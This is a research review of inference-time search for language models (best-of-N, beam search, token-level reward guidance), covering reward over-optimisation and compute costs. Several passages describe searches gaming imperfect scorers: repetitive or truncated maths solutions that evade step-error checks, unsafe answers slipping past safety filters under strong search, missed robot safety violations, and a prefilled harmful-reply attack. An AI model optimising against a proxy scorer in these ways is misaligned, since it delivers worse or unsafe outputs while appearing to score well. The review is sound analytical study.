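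They then fitted four curves to this peak, where M is the number of comparisons. R² is the share of the variation in the peaks that a curve accounts for. These are the results for the smallest scorer:

| Peak gain grows in proportion to | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The peak clearly grows much more slowly than the amount of data. It is much less certain whether it grows as log M or √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, because the two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Increasing M from 300,000 to 30 million would add 74% of the improvement seen over the measured range if the peak follows log M, and 59% if it follows √(log M). That difference would matter to developers forecasting the value of that much data.

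Results from the other settings slightly favour the square root of log M. Aouad and colleagues tried the larger scorers, a second selection method that favours high scores without always taking the top one, and noisy labels, which reversed 33.6% of the preferences. The square root fitted best in eight of the ten combinations. Its lead over log M was statistically significant for both larger scorers when the labels had no noise. For the smallest scorer with noisy labels, log M fitted marginally better.

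The researchers enlarged the datasets by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest covers 1,000. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more prompts. A developer who collected extra comparisons on the same prompts might see less improvement, because the scorer's training data would be less varied.

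The square root of the logarithm wasn't just the best of several guesses. It comes from a simple mathematical model in which the true rewards of answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. Consider any rule for choosing answers that knows the results of M comparisons and moves at most K nats away from the generator. Its average gain over the generator is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

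where p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the current prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in the brackets sets the limit. K limits the gain because a rule that stays close to the generator can't concentrate on the very best answers. M limits it because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the rule knows nothing about the rest. The most it could do is pick the best of the roughly 2pM relevant answers it knows about, and the maximum of that many normal draws grows with the square root of the logarithm.

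The researchers also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can get within a constant factor of this limit. So once K exceeds roughly log(pM), a stronger search helps little unless the scorer gets more data.

This limit explains why gains stop, but it doesn't predict that the true reward falls. In the proof, the scorer gives each answer its expected true reward given the comparisons. With such a scorer, a higher average score always means a higher average true reward, so a stronger search never lowers it. The true reward can fall only if the scorer gives high scores that its data don't justify. The assumption of normal rewards is also only approximate. When the researchers examined the gold scores for four prompts, all four distributions had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones.

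### What a gold model can and cannot show about people

The error that matters to users is the difference between the scorer's rating and what people would think on reflection. It has two parts:

score − human judgement = (score − gold reward) + (gold reward − human judgement)

Experiments with a gold model measure the first part precisely. They can show how a scorer fails when it has too little data or too few parameters to reproduce a known target, and they allow fair comparisons between scorers with the same target.

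Gao and colleagues describe the missing second part as the main limitation of their work. People sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they want. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand, trained on people's comparisons of video clips, learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. If the gold model has learned to give high scores to such answers, and the scorer learns to do the same, the measured gold reward can rise while people get worse answers.

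The gold model and the scorer may also share mistakes for other reasons. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model, the scorers and the generators all came from the GPT-3 family. When a gold model and a scorer overrate the same answer, the experiment counts it as a success. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by taking their gold model from a different family than their scorers, although large language models from different developers are trained on much of the same public text.

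At high N, the most extreme answers are unlike those the scorer trained on, and they may also be unlike those the gold model trained on. The gold model is therefore least reliable on the answers that determine whether the curve turns. In the earlier riddle example, it preferred a pothole to a sponge.

Labels from a gold model are also more consistent than human ones. In the standard setup the higher-scoring answer always wins, however small the difference, whereas people often disagree about which answer is better. Aouad and colleagues use noisy labels, which are closer to human ones, but their noise is random, while people may share a bias towards long or confident answers. The researchers leave tests with human preferences to future work.

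The overall pattern probably carries over to people. Stiennon and colleagues saw human approval rise and then fall under reinforcement learning, and Cobbe and colleagues, who used no gold model, saw accuracy fall. The exact location of the peak is much less certain. Errors that the gold model and the scorer share would make the measured curve look better than the real one, so people might prefer a smaller search than the one the gold model scores highest.

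### Images chosen by one standard and judged by another

Image generators allow the same kind of selection. Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, generated images for 200 written prompts with a two-billion-parameter model. Of their three scorers, Aesthetic Score rates how attractive an image is regardless of the prompt, CLIPScore rates how well the image matches the prompt, and ImageReward predicts which image people would prefer. The table gives the average scores when each scorer chose the best of 390 images.

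| Scorer that chose the image | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one image) | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 7.19 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| CLIPScore | 5.83 | 0.80 | 1.09 |
| ImageReward | 6.11 | 0.72 | 1.52 |

Choosing images by Aesthetic Score made them match their prompts less well. For a prompt for a metallic ring and a fluffy hat, this method selected a pretty picture with no ring. Choosing by CLIPScore improved the predicted preference but made the images less attractive. Choosing by ImageReward lowered neither of the other scores.

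Most of the drop in CLIPScore came early. Choosing the most beautiful of 54 images lowered it from 0.71 to 0.68, and extending the search to 390 images lowered it by only another 0.01. These averages show no initial improvement in the match to the prompt. If the user wants images that match the prompt, this fits the pattern in which the true reward falls from the start.

Riise and colleagues found a similar contrast on another benchmark, which checks whether images show the right objects, colours and positions. Selecting the best of 195 images by Aesthetic Score lowered the result for spatial relations from 0.26 to 0.23. Selecting by ImageReward raised the result for colours from 0.75 to 0.84, and gave at least slightly better results than a single image in all six categories.

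These results are weaker evidence of over-optimisation than the language experiments. Aesthetic Score is not designed to measure whether an image fits its prompt, so the decline reflects a poor choice of scorer more than errors that emerge at high N. The study also has no human ratings, so every judgement of quality in it comes from another automatic measure.

### Robot actions and missed safety violations

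In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested best-of-N on a simulated robot arm. At each decision, their generator, π0.5, used camera images and a written instruction to propose N short sequences of movements. A scorer predicted the outcome of each sequence over five control steps, and the arm carried out the highest-scoring one before the next decision. The score gave equal weight to progress on the task and to avoiding safety violations, such as touching a simulated human hand.

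The scorer in this experiment was a physics simulator with known errors added, not a learned model. One version had random errors, typically about 10 centimetres, in the predicted positions of objects. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The researchers then re-scored the selected movements with the accurate simulator to measure how good they really were over those five steps.

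The researchers ran 60 task variants ten times each, with N between 1 and 75. The figures for the flawed scorers are averages over the three kinds of error.

| | N = 1 | N = 75, flawed scorers | N = 75, accurate scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| At least one violation | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

Overall, the larger search did not make results worse, but the errors prevented about half of the possible gain in safe completion and most of the possible reduction in violations.

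Safe completion did fall in some groups of tasks as N increased. In the hardest tasks near simulated people, with an arm model that responded too strongly, it fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75. In a larger set of runs, it fell similarly, from 77% to 64%. When the arm had to hand over a soda can and the scorer made position errors, safe completion fell from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75, but each figure comes from only ten attempts. Khattar and colleagues say they picked these groups after seeing the results. With so many combinations of task and error, a few large drops could occur by chance.

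The drop from 82% to 70% also doesn't fit the definition of over-optimisation, because the scorer's average predicted reward fell over the same range. The easiest obstacle-avoidance tasks with position errors are a better example. Between N = 30 and N = 75, the average predicted reward of the selected movements rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while their accurate reward fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217 and safe completion from 32% to 20%.

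The researchers also tried soft selection, which picks a candidate at random but favours those with higher scores. At N = 75 it raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the arm model responded too weakly, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly. With position errors, safe completion rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. These figures use the best of four settings for each kind of error. Each rate comes from 600 attempts, so if the attempts are independent, a gain of just over four points is only about one and a half standard errors. Soft selection looks promising, but these results are not precise enough to show how much it helps.

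Both of the larger figures are above the 49.8% that the accurate scorer reached by always taking the top candidate. This may be chance, or it may be because even the accurate simulator simulates only five steps ahead, so its score is still a proxy for finishing the whole task safely.

The clearest effect of a larger search was an increase in violations that the scorer failed to predict. On recorded decisions from 40 of the task variants, Khattar and colleagues applied a stricter rule that discards every candidate with a predicted violation, then takes the remaining one that makes the most progress. With position errors, this rule chose an unsafe movement at 95 decisions with 5 candidates and at 161 with 75. Part of the increase may come from 268 decisions that they left out at N = 5 because every candidate had a predicted violation. But missed violations also roughly tripled between small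 and large searches for the other two kinds of error, where the researchers used the ordinary score. A rule based only on the scorer's predictions cannot remove these choices, because the scorer predicts no violation for them.

The same problem can arise when a language model's answers pass through a learned safety filter before a reward model picks the best one. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show that searching harder for reward can increasingly favour unsafe answers that the filter wrongly accepted, even when the filter and the reward model both have small average errors. This happens when those unsafe answers are more likely than safe ones to get extremely high reward scores. It is the tail competition described earlier, here between safe and unsafe answers.

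## Search that scores unfinished answers

Unlike best-of-N, beam search drops low-scoring solutions before they are finished. This saves compute on solutions that have already gone wrong, but one low score can also eliminate a solution that would have turned out right.

### How beam search and lookahead search work

The version of beam search that Snell and colleagues tested has two settings: N, the number of partial solutions, and M, the number of ways to continue each one the search keeps.

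1. The generator writes N first steps.
2. A process reward model scores each of them.
3. The search keeps the N/M with the highest scores and drops the rest.
4. The generator writes M next steps for each survivor, which brings the total back to N.
5. The search repeats steps 2 to 4 until the solutions are complete, for up to 40 rounds.

The search then groups the finished solutions by final answer, adds up the scores in each group and returns the answer with the highest total.

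Suppose N is 4 and M is 2, and the four first steps score 0.62, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.31. The search keeps the top two. If only the step that scored 0.59 leads to a correct answer, the search has discarded it over a difference of 0.01. Every later solution continues from one of the two kept steps, so even perfectly accurate scores in the remaining rounds could not recover that answer. Best-of-4 would have finished all four solutions before scoring them, so the scorer could still have ranked the correct one first.

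Lookahead search is meant to make the early scores more reliable. For each candidate step, the generator writes up to k further steps at temperature 0, and the scorer rates the end of this preview instead of the step itself. Beam search is the special case where k = 0. Because the previews require extra generation, Snell and colleagues count a search that follows N partial solutions at a time as N × (k + 1) samples. With a budget of 256 samples and k = 3, N can be only 64.

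### Why pruning helps small searches most

An invented example shows the trade-off. A problem takes ten steps, and the generator gets each step right 70% of the time, so a complete solution is correct 2.8% of the time. A simple guided search keeps one partial solution, generates n continuations at each step, and keeps the one with the highest score. Over ten steps, it generates as much text as n complete solutions. The table gives the chance of producing at least one correct solution. The last column assumes that when at least one continuation is right, the scorer picks a right one 90% of the time.

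| n | n independent solutions | Guided search, perfect scorer | Guided search, scorer right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 11% | 92% | 32% |
| 16 | 37% | over 99% | 35% |
| 100 | 94% | over 99% | 35% |

With four continuations, even the imperfect scorer makes success three times as likely. But it has to choose correctly at all ten steps, and a 90% chance at each step gives a 35% chance overall. More continuations can't raise the success rate above that limit, while independent sampling keeps improving with more samples. A real search keeps several partial solutions, so one wrong choice is less likely to ruin the answer, but errors still accumulate over the steps.

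Repeated selection also optimises much harder against the scorer. Choosing the best of 16 continuations shifts the output distribution by up to 1.84 nats of KL divergence, and these divergences add up across steps, so ten such choices can shift it by up to 18.4 nats. Best-of-N would need about 250 million samples to shift it that far. A modest beam search can therefore reach unusual, overrated solutions that best-of-N would almost never find.

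### The 2024 results on MATH

Snell and colleagues compared the methods on 500 competition problems from MATH, using budgets of up to 256 solutions. Their generator, PaLM 2-S*, is now several generations old, so the pattern of results matters more than the exact budgets. The scorer was the process reward model they trained on PaLM 2's own solutions.

With small budgets, beam search did much better than best-of-N. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and with large budgets it often did worse. The result also depended on the difficulty of the problem. The researchers sorted the problems into five levels according to how often the generator solved them in 2,048 attempts, then compared the methods at budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256:

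- On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-N did not.
- On the third and fourth levels, beam search consistently did better than best-of-N.
- On the hardest level, neither method made much progress.

Snell and colleagues suggest that this is because the scorer is already mostly right on easy problems, so a stronger search mainly amplifies any irrelevant features the scorer has learned to reward. On harder problems, they suggest, the generator rarely produces a correct solution by itself, and the scorer's guidance makes one more likely.

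The solutions showed signs of over-optimisation. Some ended in repetitive steps that added almost no information, and others consisted of only one or two steps. Both could plausibly exploit a scorer that checks for errors, because repeating earlier work introduces no new mistakes and a very short solution has little room for them.

Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget. Snell and colleagues suggest that it exploited the scorer more effectively, but they also point to the computation that the previews use. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because a lookahead search with the same budget follows fewer partial solutions.

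Since the best method depended on difficulty, the researchers also tried choosing a method for each difficulty level. With small budgets, this nearly matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. That comparison excludes the 2,048 samples per problem they used to estimate difficulty. To save compute in practice, a developer would need a way to estimate difficulty with far fewer samples or far less compute.

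### How often the search loses every correct path

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, examined pruning separately from the choice of a final answer. They measured coverage, which counts a problem as solved if any finished solution is correct. Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B generated the solutions. The scorers were a process reward model, which predicted whether each step was correct, and a value model, which they trained on the correctness of final answers to estimate a partial solution's chance of success.

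Each beam search kept b partial solutions, had the generator write eight continuations of each, and ended with b complete solutions. The researchers compared these with b independent samples. This comparison favours beam search because it generates roughly eight times as much text for the same b.

The table shows beam search's coverage minus that of independent sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath at each of the five official difficulty levels of MATH.

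| Scorer | Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Value model | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

At every level, beam search helped when it produced one solution but hurt when it produced 32. Independent sampling overtook it between 4 and 16 solutions, depending on the scorer and the problems. The losses were larger on unfamiliar problems. When the researchers trained the models without Level 5 problems, the value model's deficit on that level grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points.

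These losses were mostly larger on hard problems, while Snell and colleagues found that beam search helped on moderately hard problems and hurt on easy ones. The two results are based on different measures. A test of coverage counts a problem as solved if any one of, say, 32 independent attempts is correct, but a user who gets a single answer benefits only if the scorer picks a correct one. Beam search can improve the chosen answer while lowering coverage, because its finished solutions tend to share early steps and make the same mistakes. The difficulty levels differ too, since Snell and colleagues based theirs on the generator's success rate. When the search returned only one solution, Yu and colleagues also found the largest gains on problems of moderate difficulty.

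To find out where the searches failed, Yu and colleagues had the generator finish each partial solution 4 times on GSM8K or 16 times on MATH. They called a partial solution valid if any of these attempts reached the right answer. Between 77% and 89% of failures in searches guided by the value model occurred because the search dropped all its valid partial solutions. In the rest, the generator had not produced a valid one at some step. These shares depend on a generous test, since the generator can reach the right answer from a flawed partial solution by luck.

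More candidates did not fix the problem. As the researchers increased the number of first steps to as many as 256, more problems had at least one valid first step, but the chance that the scorer kept a valid one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. Failures were most common where few candidates were valid.

Selecting candidates partly at random worked better than always keeping the highest-scoring ones. In Yu and colleagues' test, the chance of selecting a candidate depended on its score divided by a temperature, as in token sampling. On problems from unfamiliar levels, a temperature of 10 raised the share of selections that kept a valid partial solution by 11.2 percentage points. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, as the value model's training labels do, this is close to picking at random, because a candidate that scores 1 is only about 1.1 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores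 0. The scorer may have ranked similar candidates together, so the highest-scoring ones were often all wrong at once. The researchers tested only single selections, so we don't know how much this method would improve a full search.

They also tried finishing each partial solution once and scoring the result with the same value model. They tested three ways of mixing this score with the original partial score, and ignoring the partial score entirely worked best, with gains of 1.7 to 6.0 points. This suggests that the value model scored complete solutions more reliably than unfinished ones.

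### How large a pool the scorer can handle

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on the number of candidates that a scorer can usefully compare at one step. It assumes that exactly one of the n candidates is correct, that this candidate is better than the others by Δ, and that the scorer adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every score.

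The correct candidate gets one draw of noise, while the wrong ones get n − 1 draws between them. The highest of these adds roughly σ × √(2 log(n − 1)) to the best wrong score. Setting this bonus equal to the quality gap Δ gives the largest useful pool:

n̂ = 1 + exp( Δ² / (2σ²) )

In their version of beam search, k surviving paths each get k continuations, so a width of k means a pool of k² candidates. The formula is very sensitive to the quality of the scorer:

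| Δ/σ | Largest useful pool | Largest useful width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

Dalal and colleagues tested two scorers on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including maths, medicine and logic. One scorer was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model that wrote it, and this search favoured solutions with low perplexity. The other was a process reward model with seven billion parameters. They ran the search at widths 1 to 4, with no selection at width 1. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

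| Generator | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

Scoring with perplexity gave no real gain with Qwen and lost 5.4 points with Llama and 3.9 with Mistral. Scoring with the process reward model gained 3.4 to 8.9 points. If the runs are independent, the losses are at most about one and a half standard errors and the gains about two, so the difference between the scorers is clearer than any single loss.

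With the process reward model, the better scorer, all three generators did best at width 4, the widest search tested, so the researchers did not find a width beyond which results got worse. They stopped at width 4 because a single subject with one random seed took about a week on one GPU.

In one logged biology question, the search chose a path to a wrong answer over a path to the right one because the wrong path's perplexity score was 0.009 higher. A search of width 4 should have kept both paths, so the example illustrates a narrow ranking mistake more than it does pruning. In 44% of 2,770 perplexity-based selections on biology questions, the top two scores were less than 0.1 apart.

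### Why equal noise causes trouble in this model

Under tail competition, incorrect answers overtake correct ones in a large search only if the incorrect answers' scores have a wider spread or a higher mean. Dalal and colleagues predict the same problem even though every score is equally noisy, because they assume that only one candidate is correct, however large the pool.

Suppose Δ is 2σ, and measure scores in units of σ. In a pool of 1,000 candidates with one correct, the best wrong candidate gets a noise bonus of about 3.2 on average, which is more than the correct candidate's advantage of 2. If 10% of the candidates (100) are correct instead, the best of them gets a bonus of about 2.5 on top of its advantage, so it scores about 4.5, well above the best wrong candidate. If the fraction of correct candidates stays constant as the pool grows, their best score keeps rising too.

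Best-of-N draws repeatedly from the same generator, so it is natural to assume that a constant fraction of candidates is correct. Assuming a single correct candidate better fits a difficult step where almost every continuation is wrong. Dalal and colleagues call their single-candidate assumption a worst case and note that beam search keeps several candidates, so the correct one can survive without the top score. They therefore treat their limit as a lower bound on the safe width.

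The formula also doesn't locate the point at which search becomes worse than no search. With equal noise and a positive Δ, choosing by score always beats choosing at random from the same pool. For example, when Δ is twice σ, the formula puts the limit at about 8 candidates. By numerical integration, the correct candidate has a 71% chance of getting the top score in a pool of 8, compared with a 12.5% chance of being picked at random. In a pool of 1,000, those chances are 12% and 0.1%.

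If perplexity did make Llama worse, equal noise can't fully explain why. Perhaps the generator assigned especially high probability to some wrong solutions, which would make its scoring errors depend on quality. The researchers also didn't measure Δ and σ independently. They inferred from the results that the useful pool size was about 2 for perplexity and at least 16 for the process reward model, so the experiment illustrates the formula but is not a strong test of it.

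### Guarantees for beam search

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, prove results about a different kind of beam search, which ranks partial answers by the generator's own probabilities and uses the reward model only to choose among the finished answers. The search has no direct access to the probabilities, so it estimates them by sampling N next tokens after each partial answer and counting how often each token appears.

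The required number of samples, N, depends on the least likely token in the best answer. Let C be one divided by that token's probability. In the worst cases, ordinary beam search has at least an even chance of losing the best answer if N is no more than C²/16, which is 625 samples when the probability is 1%. Because language models have large vocabularies, a few rare tokens always turn up by chance. In a small sample, their frequencies look too high, and they can displace the right token from the beam. He and colleagues add a filter that drops tokens whose frequency falls below a threshold, so the required N grows roughly in proportion to C instead of C².

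Filtered beam search has a large advantage over best-of-N for long answers. If the best answer has ten tokens and the generator gives each a probability of one half, a complete sample matches it once in 1,024 attempts on average, and each additional token doubles that number. The computation that filtered beam search needs depends on the hardest single token and grows only as a power of the length.

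The guarantee has a second part, for errors in the reward model. These can cost up to

2 × √C̄ × ε

plus the reward model's error on the best answer. Here ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers, and C̄ is one divided by the probability of the whole best answer. In the ten-token example, C̄ is 1,024, so the bound multiplies ε by 64. An error of 0.01 could cost 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. Extra samples and wider beams don't reduce this term, and He and colleagues show that some problems do incur a loss of this order.

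The proof also requires that, at every length, the opening of the best answer is more probable than any other opening of the same length. This is a strong condition, because if it holds, someone who could see the generator's probabilities could find the best answer without search by taking the most likely token every time. The researchers construct a case where the condition fails and a beam of width 1 loses the best answer at least three quarters of the time, whatever the sample size. They leave process reward models to future work, so the guarantee doesn't cover the searches that Snell, Yu and Dalal and their colleagues tested.

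### Guiding every token

A search can also use the scorer before each token. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, take the k tokens that the generator considers most likely, add each one to the text so far, and run a reward model on the result. They then rank the tokens by

log-probability of the token + w × reward of the text including the token

The program either takes the token with the highest total or samples one, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen. In most of the experiments k was 10, so the reward model scored ten texts for every token in the answer.

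The weight w controls the strength of the search. Suppose an answer about the wine stain could begin with "Blot", which has probability 0.6 and reward 1.0, or "Soak", which has probability 0.2 and reward 1.5. With w = 1 the totals are 0.49 and −0.11, so "Blot" wins. With w = 3 they are 2.49 and 2.89, so "Soak" wins. The choice changes at about w = 2.2. If w is zero, the reward has no effect, and if w is very large, the generator has little effect beyond determining which ten tokens are eligible.

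Khanov and colleagues tested the method on a version of LLaMA-7B they had trained to give helpful and harmless answers. With w = 1.5, the average reward was about 20% higher than when the program always took the most likely token. GPT-4 judged the guided answers at least as good in 64% of 300 comparisons. Raising w increased the average reward only up to a point, after which the reward fell. Large values of w also made answers less related to their prompts, as measured by a separate language model.

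This decline differs from over-optimisation as defined here, because the proxy reward of the finished answers fell too. The search raises the reward of the unfinished text at each token, which may not produce the finished answer with the highest reward. Khanov and colleagues suspect that large weights favour short-term rewards. They used the same reward model to guide the answers and measure their average reward, so that average can't show where true quality peaked.

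### Why complete answers don't teach a scorer to judge openings

ARGS relies on a reward model trained only on complete answers. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such a model can give an unfinished answer any score without increasing its training loss. The loss compares the scores of two complete answers, so it does not constrain the scores of unfinished ones.

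In their example, a reward model scores every complete answer correctly and gives zero to every unfinished one. It would pass any test on complete answers. But ARGS would add the same zero to every candidate token until the very end, so the generator would write nearly the whole answer without guidance from the reward model. Real reward models are unlikely to be this extreme, because they use the same parameters to read finished and unfinished text. Still, their training does not ensure that their scores for unfinished answers are meaningful.

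It is also unclear how to score an opening that could lead to both good and bad answers. "Soak it in", for example, could be followed by "cold water" or by "bleach". Suppose one opening leads equally often to an answer worth 9 and an answer worth 0, while another always leads to an answer worth 7. The second opening has the higher average, 7 against 4.5, but the first has the higher best outcome, 9 against 7. The average is the better score if the generator will finish the answer unaided. Using the best outcome makes sense only if the rest of the search can reliably find it.

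Rashid and colleagues train the reward model directly on openings. They cut both answers in each human comparison to the same length and label the opening of the preferred answer as better. Many of these labels are wrong for the openings, since two answers may differ only near the end. With enough data, however, the scores reflect how likely each opening is to lead to the preferred answer.

On a summarisation task, the new scorer raised the average reward from 1.57 with ARGS to 2.36, as measured by a separate reward model on 100 examples. In English-to-German translation, ARGS lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 31.7 to 29.4, and the new scorer raised it to 33.2. The translation scores have standard errors of about 3.5, so the differences may be due to chance. Best-of-10 scored slightly lower than the new scorer on summaries, at 2.2, but much higher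 on dialogue, at 0.17 compared with −0.88.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring an opening by its best possible completion instead. Training alternates between two goals: ranking complete answers as people did, and making the score of each opening equal to the highest score among its one-token extensions. If the second goal is met at every length, each opening's score equals the highest score of any complete answer that begins with it. This makes the guidance consistent, but the scores still depend on the reward model's judgment, so an opening could get a high score because it leads to one badly overrated answer.

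### Using the scorer's gradients

In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) use the reward model to propose tokens as well as rank them. The reward model's gradient shows how its score would respond to small changes in its input. They can therefore estimate which tokens would raise the score without running the model separately on each one.

The GGRO method intervenes only where the generator is uncertain, that is, where it spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. At such a point, the program uses the gradient to choose a token and inserts it, and the generator continues until the next uncertain point. The program repeats this a few times, scores each version of the segment with the reward model and keeps the best.

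With an eight-billion-parameter Llama generator, GGRO reached 54.0% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, compared with 52.5% for best-of-64 and 44.1% for a single answer. Accuracy was 52.9% when Lin and Zhang sampled the segments from the generator instead of using the gradient, so the gradient contributed only part of the gain. It made a larger difference in a safety test in which an attacker writes the beginning of a harmful reply for the generator to continue. The attacks succeeded 26% of the time with gradients and 38% without them.

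Lin and Zhang also increased the compute for both methods on MMLU-Pro. The accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell while its reward kept rising, which is over-optimisation. GGRO's accuracy rose throughout, and its reward levelled off. Lin and Zhang attribute this to choosing among only a few versions of each segment, which makes it less likely that a version is chosen because of an extreme scoring error. But they tested GGRO with at most 8 versions of a segment and best-of-N with up to 48 complete answers, so GGRO's accuracy might also fall in a larger search.

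## How the cost grows with model size

Comparing searches as different as GGRO and best-of-N requires a common measure of computation. Researchers usually count floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication.

### Counting the operations in best-of-N

A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token. It multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Processing T tokens with a model of P parameters therefore takes about

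2 × P × T FLOPs

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard approximation for both generators and scorers. A generator does this computation once for each token it writes, and a scorer once for each token it reads.

In best-of-N, the generator writes N answers of T tokens and the scorer reads them all. If Pg and Ps are the two models' parameter counts, the cost is

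2 × N × T × (Pg + Ps)

The compute for one unscored answer is 2 × T × Pg, so the search takes N × (1 + Ps/Pg) times as much. The table applies this to 64 answers of 1,000 tokens each. In the table, 8B means eight billion parameters.

| Generator | Scorer | FLOPs for best-of-64 | Multiple of one unscored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 8B | 2.0 × 10^15 | 128 |
| 70B | 70B | 1.8 × 10^16 | 128 |
| 70B | 8B | 1.0 × 10^16 | 71 |
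| 8B | 70B | 1.0 × 10^16 | 624 |

The compute needed for search grows in proportion to model size, so the 70B pair uses 8.75 times as much as the 8B pair. A single answer from the larger generator also takes 8.75 times as much compute, so search with either pair uses 128 times the compute of a single answer. This multiple depends only on N and the ratio of scorer size to generator size. A smaller scorer reduces it, but at N = 64 it can't fall below 64 because the generator still has to produce 64 answers.

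Compute rises in direct proportion to N, while the benefit of selection rises far more slowly. In the earlier example of a gold reward curve, about 50 samples achieved 90% of the best possible gain, and 1,400 achieved all of it. With a generator and scorer of equal size, those searches use 100 and 2,800 times as much compute as generating one answer. Beyond 1,400 samples, a larger search would use more compute and produce worse answers.

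### What the formula leaves out

Both models must also read the prompt. Fadeeva and colleagues count the prompt once per model, which is right if the program stores the results of reading it and reuses them for every answer. Suppose the task is to summarise a 4,000-token report in 200 tokens, with N = 64. A scorer that reads the report once and then all the summaries processes 16,800 tokens. If it rereads the report with each summary, it processes 268,800 tokens, 16 times as many.

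Each new token takes more computation as the text gets longer. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, compares each new token with every earlier one, an operation called attention. In a typical 8B model, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in each layer, this takes about half a million FLOPs per earlier token. Attention adds only about 3% to the 16 billion FLOPs in the basic formula at the 1,000th token, but roughly doubles them by the 30,000th.

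Sparse models use only some of their parameters for each token, so P in the formula should be the number used per token. A sparse generator with 100 billion parameters that uses 10 billion per token does about as much arithmetic as a dense 10B model, although it needs memory for all 100 billion. If it were paired with a dense 8B scorer, scoring would take 44% of the computation.

The formula also assumes that the scorer only reads the answer. Some scorers write an argument before they give a score, and each token of it takes compute. A scorer that writes 2,000 tokens about a 1,000-token answer uses three times as much compute as one that only reads the answer.

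Finally, the search can change T. Fadeeva and colleagues ran a beam search that kept five partial solutions and tried five continuations of each. With a 3B Llama generator and a scorer that judged whether each step was correct, the search generated 42,567 tokens per problem. The same beam search generated 15,646 when the scorer predicted the final outcome instead, about as many as 25 independent solutions (15,260). They note that a step can be correct without making progress, for example by restating the problem. A search that favours such steps would produce longer solutions, so a flaw in the scorer may have increased the number of tokens as well as the risk of a wrong answer.

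### Scoring every step or every token

When a transformer processes a token, it computes intermediate results, called keys and values, that it uses again for every later token. A program can store them in a key–value cache in memory, so that the model only has to process new tokens. Without a cache, the model has to process the whole text again for each token it generates.

Best-of-N scores each answer once, so the scorer has nothing to reuse except the prompt. For a search that scores unfinished answers, the cache matters a great deal. Suppose a beam search follows N partial solutions through S steps of equal length. With a cache, the scorer reads each token once, and the cost is the same as for best-of-N. Without one, the scorer reads one step in the first round, two in the second and so on, which adds up to (S + 1)/2 times as much text. The multiple becomes

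N × (1 + (S + 1)/2 × Ps/Pg)

Token-by-token guidance such as ARGS writes a single answer but scores k possible continuations at every token. If the scorer has a cache, it processes k new tokens at each step, and the multiple is 1 + k × Ps/Pg. Without a cache, it rereads the whole text so far k times at each step, and the multiple is 1 + k × (T + 1)/2 × Ps/Pg.

The table gives these multiples for 1,000-token answers, with a generator and scorer of equal size. The generator has a cache in every case.

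| Search | Scorer with a cache | Scorer without a cache |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 128 | 128 |
| Beam search, 64 partial solutions, ten steps | 128 | 416 |
| Token guidance, ten candidates per token | 11 | about 5,000 |

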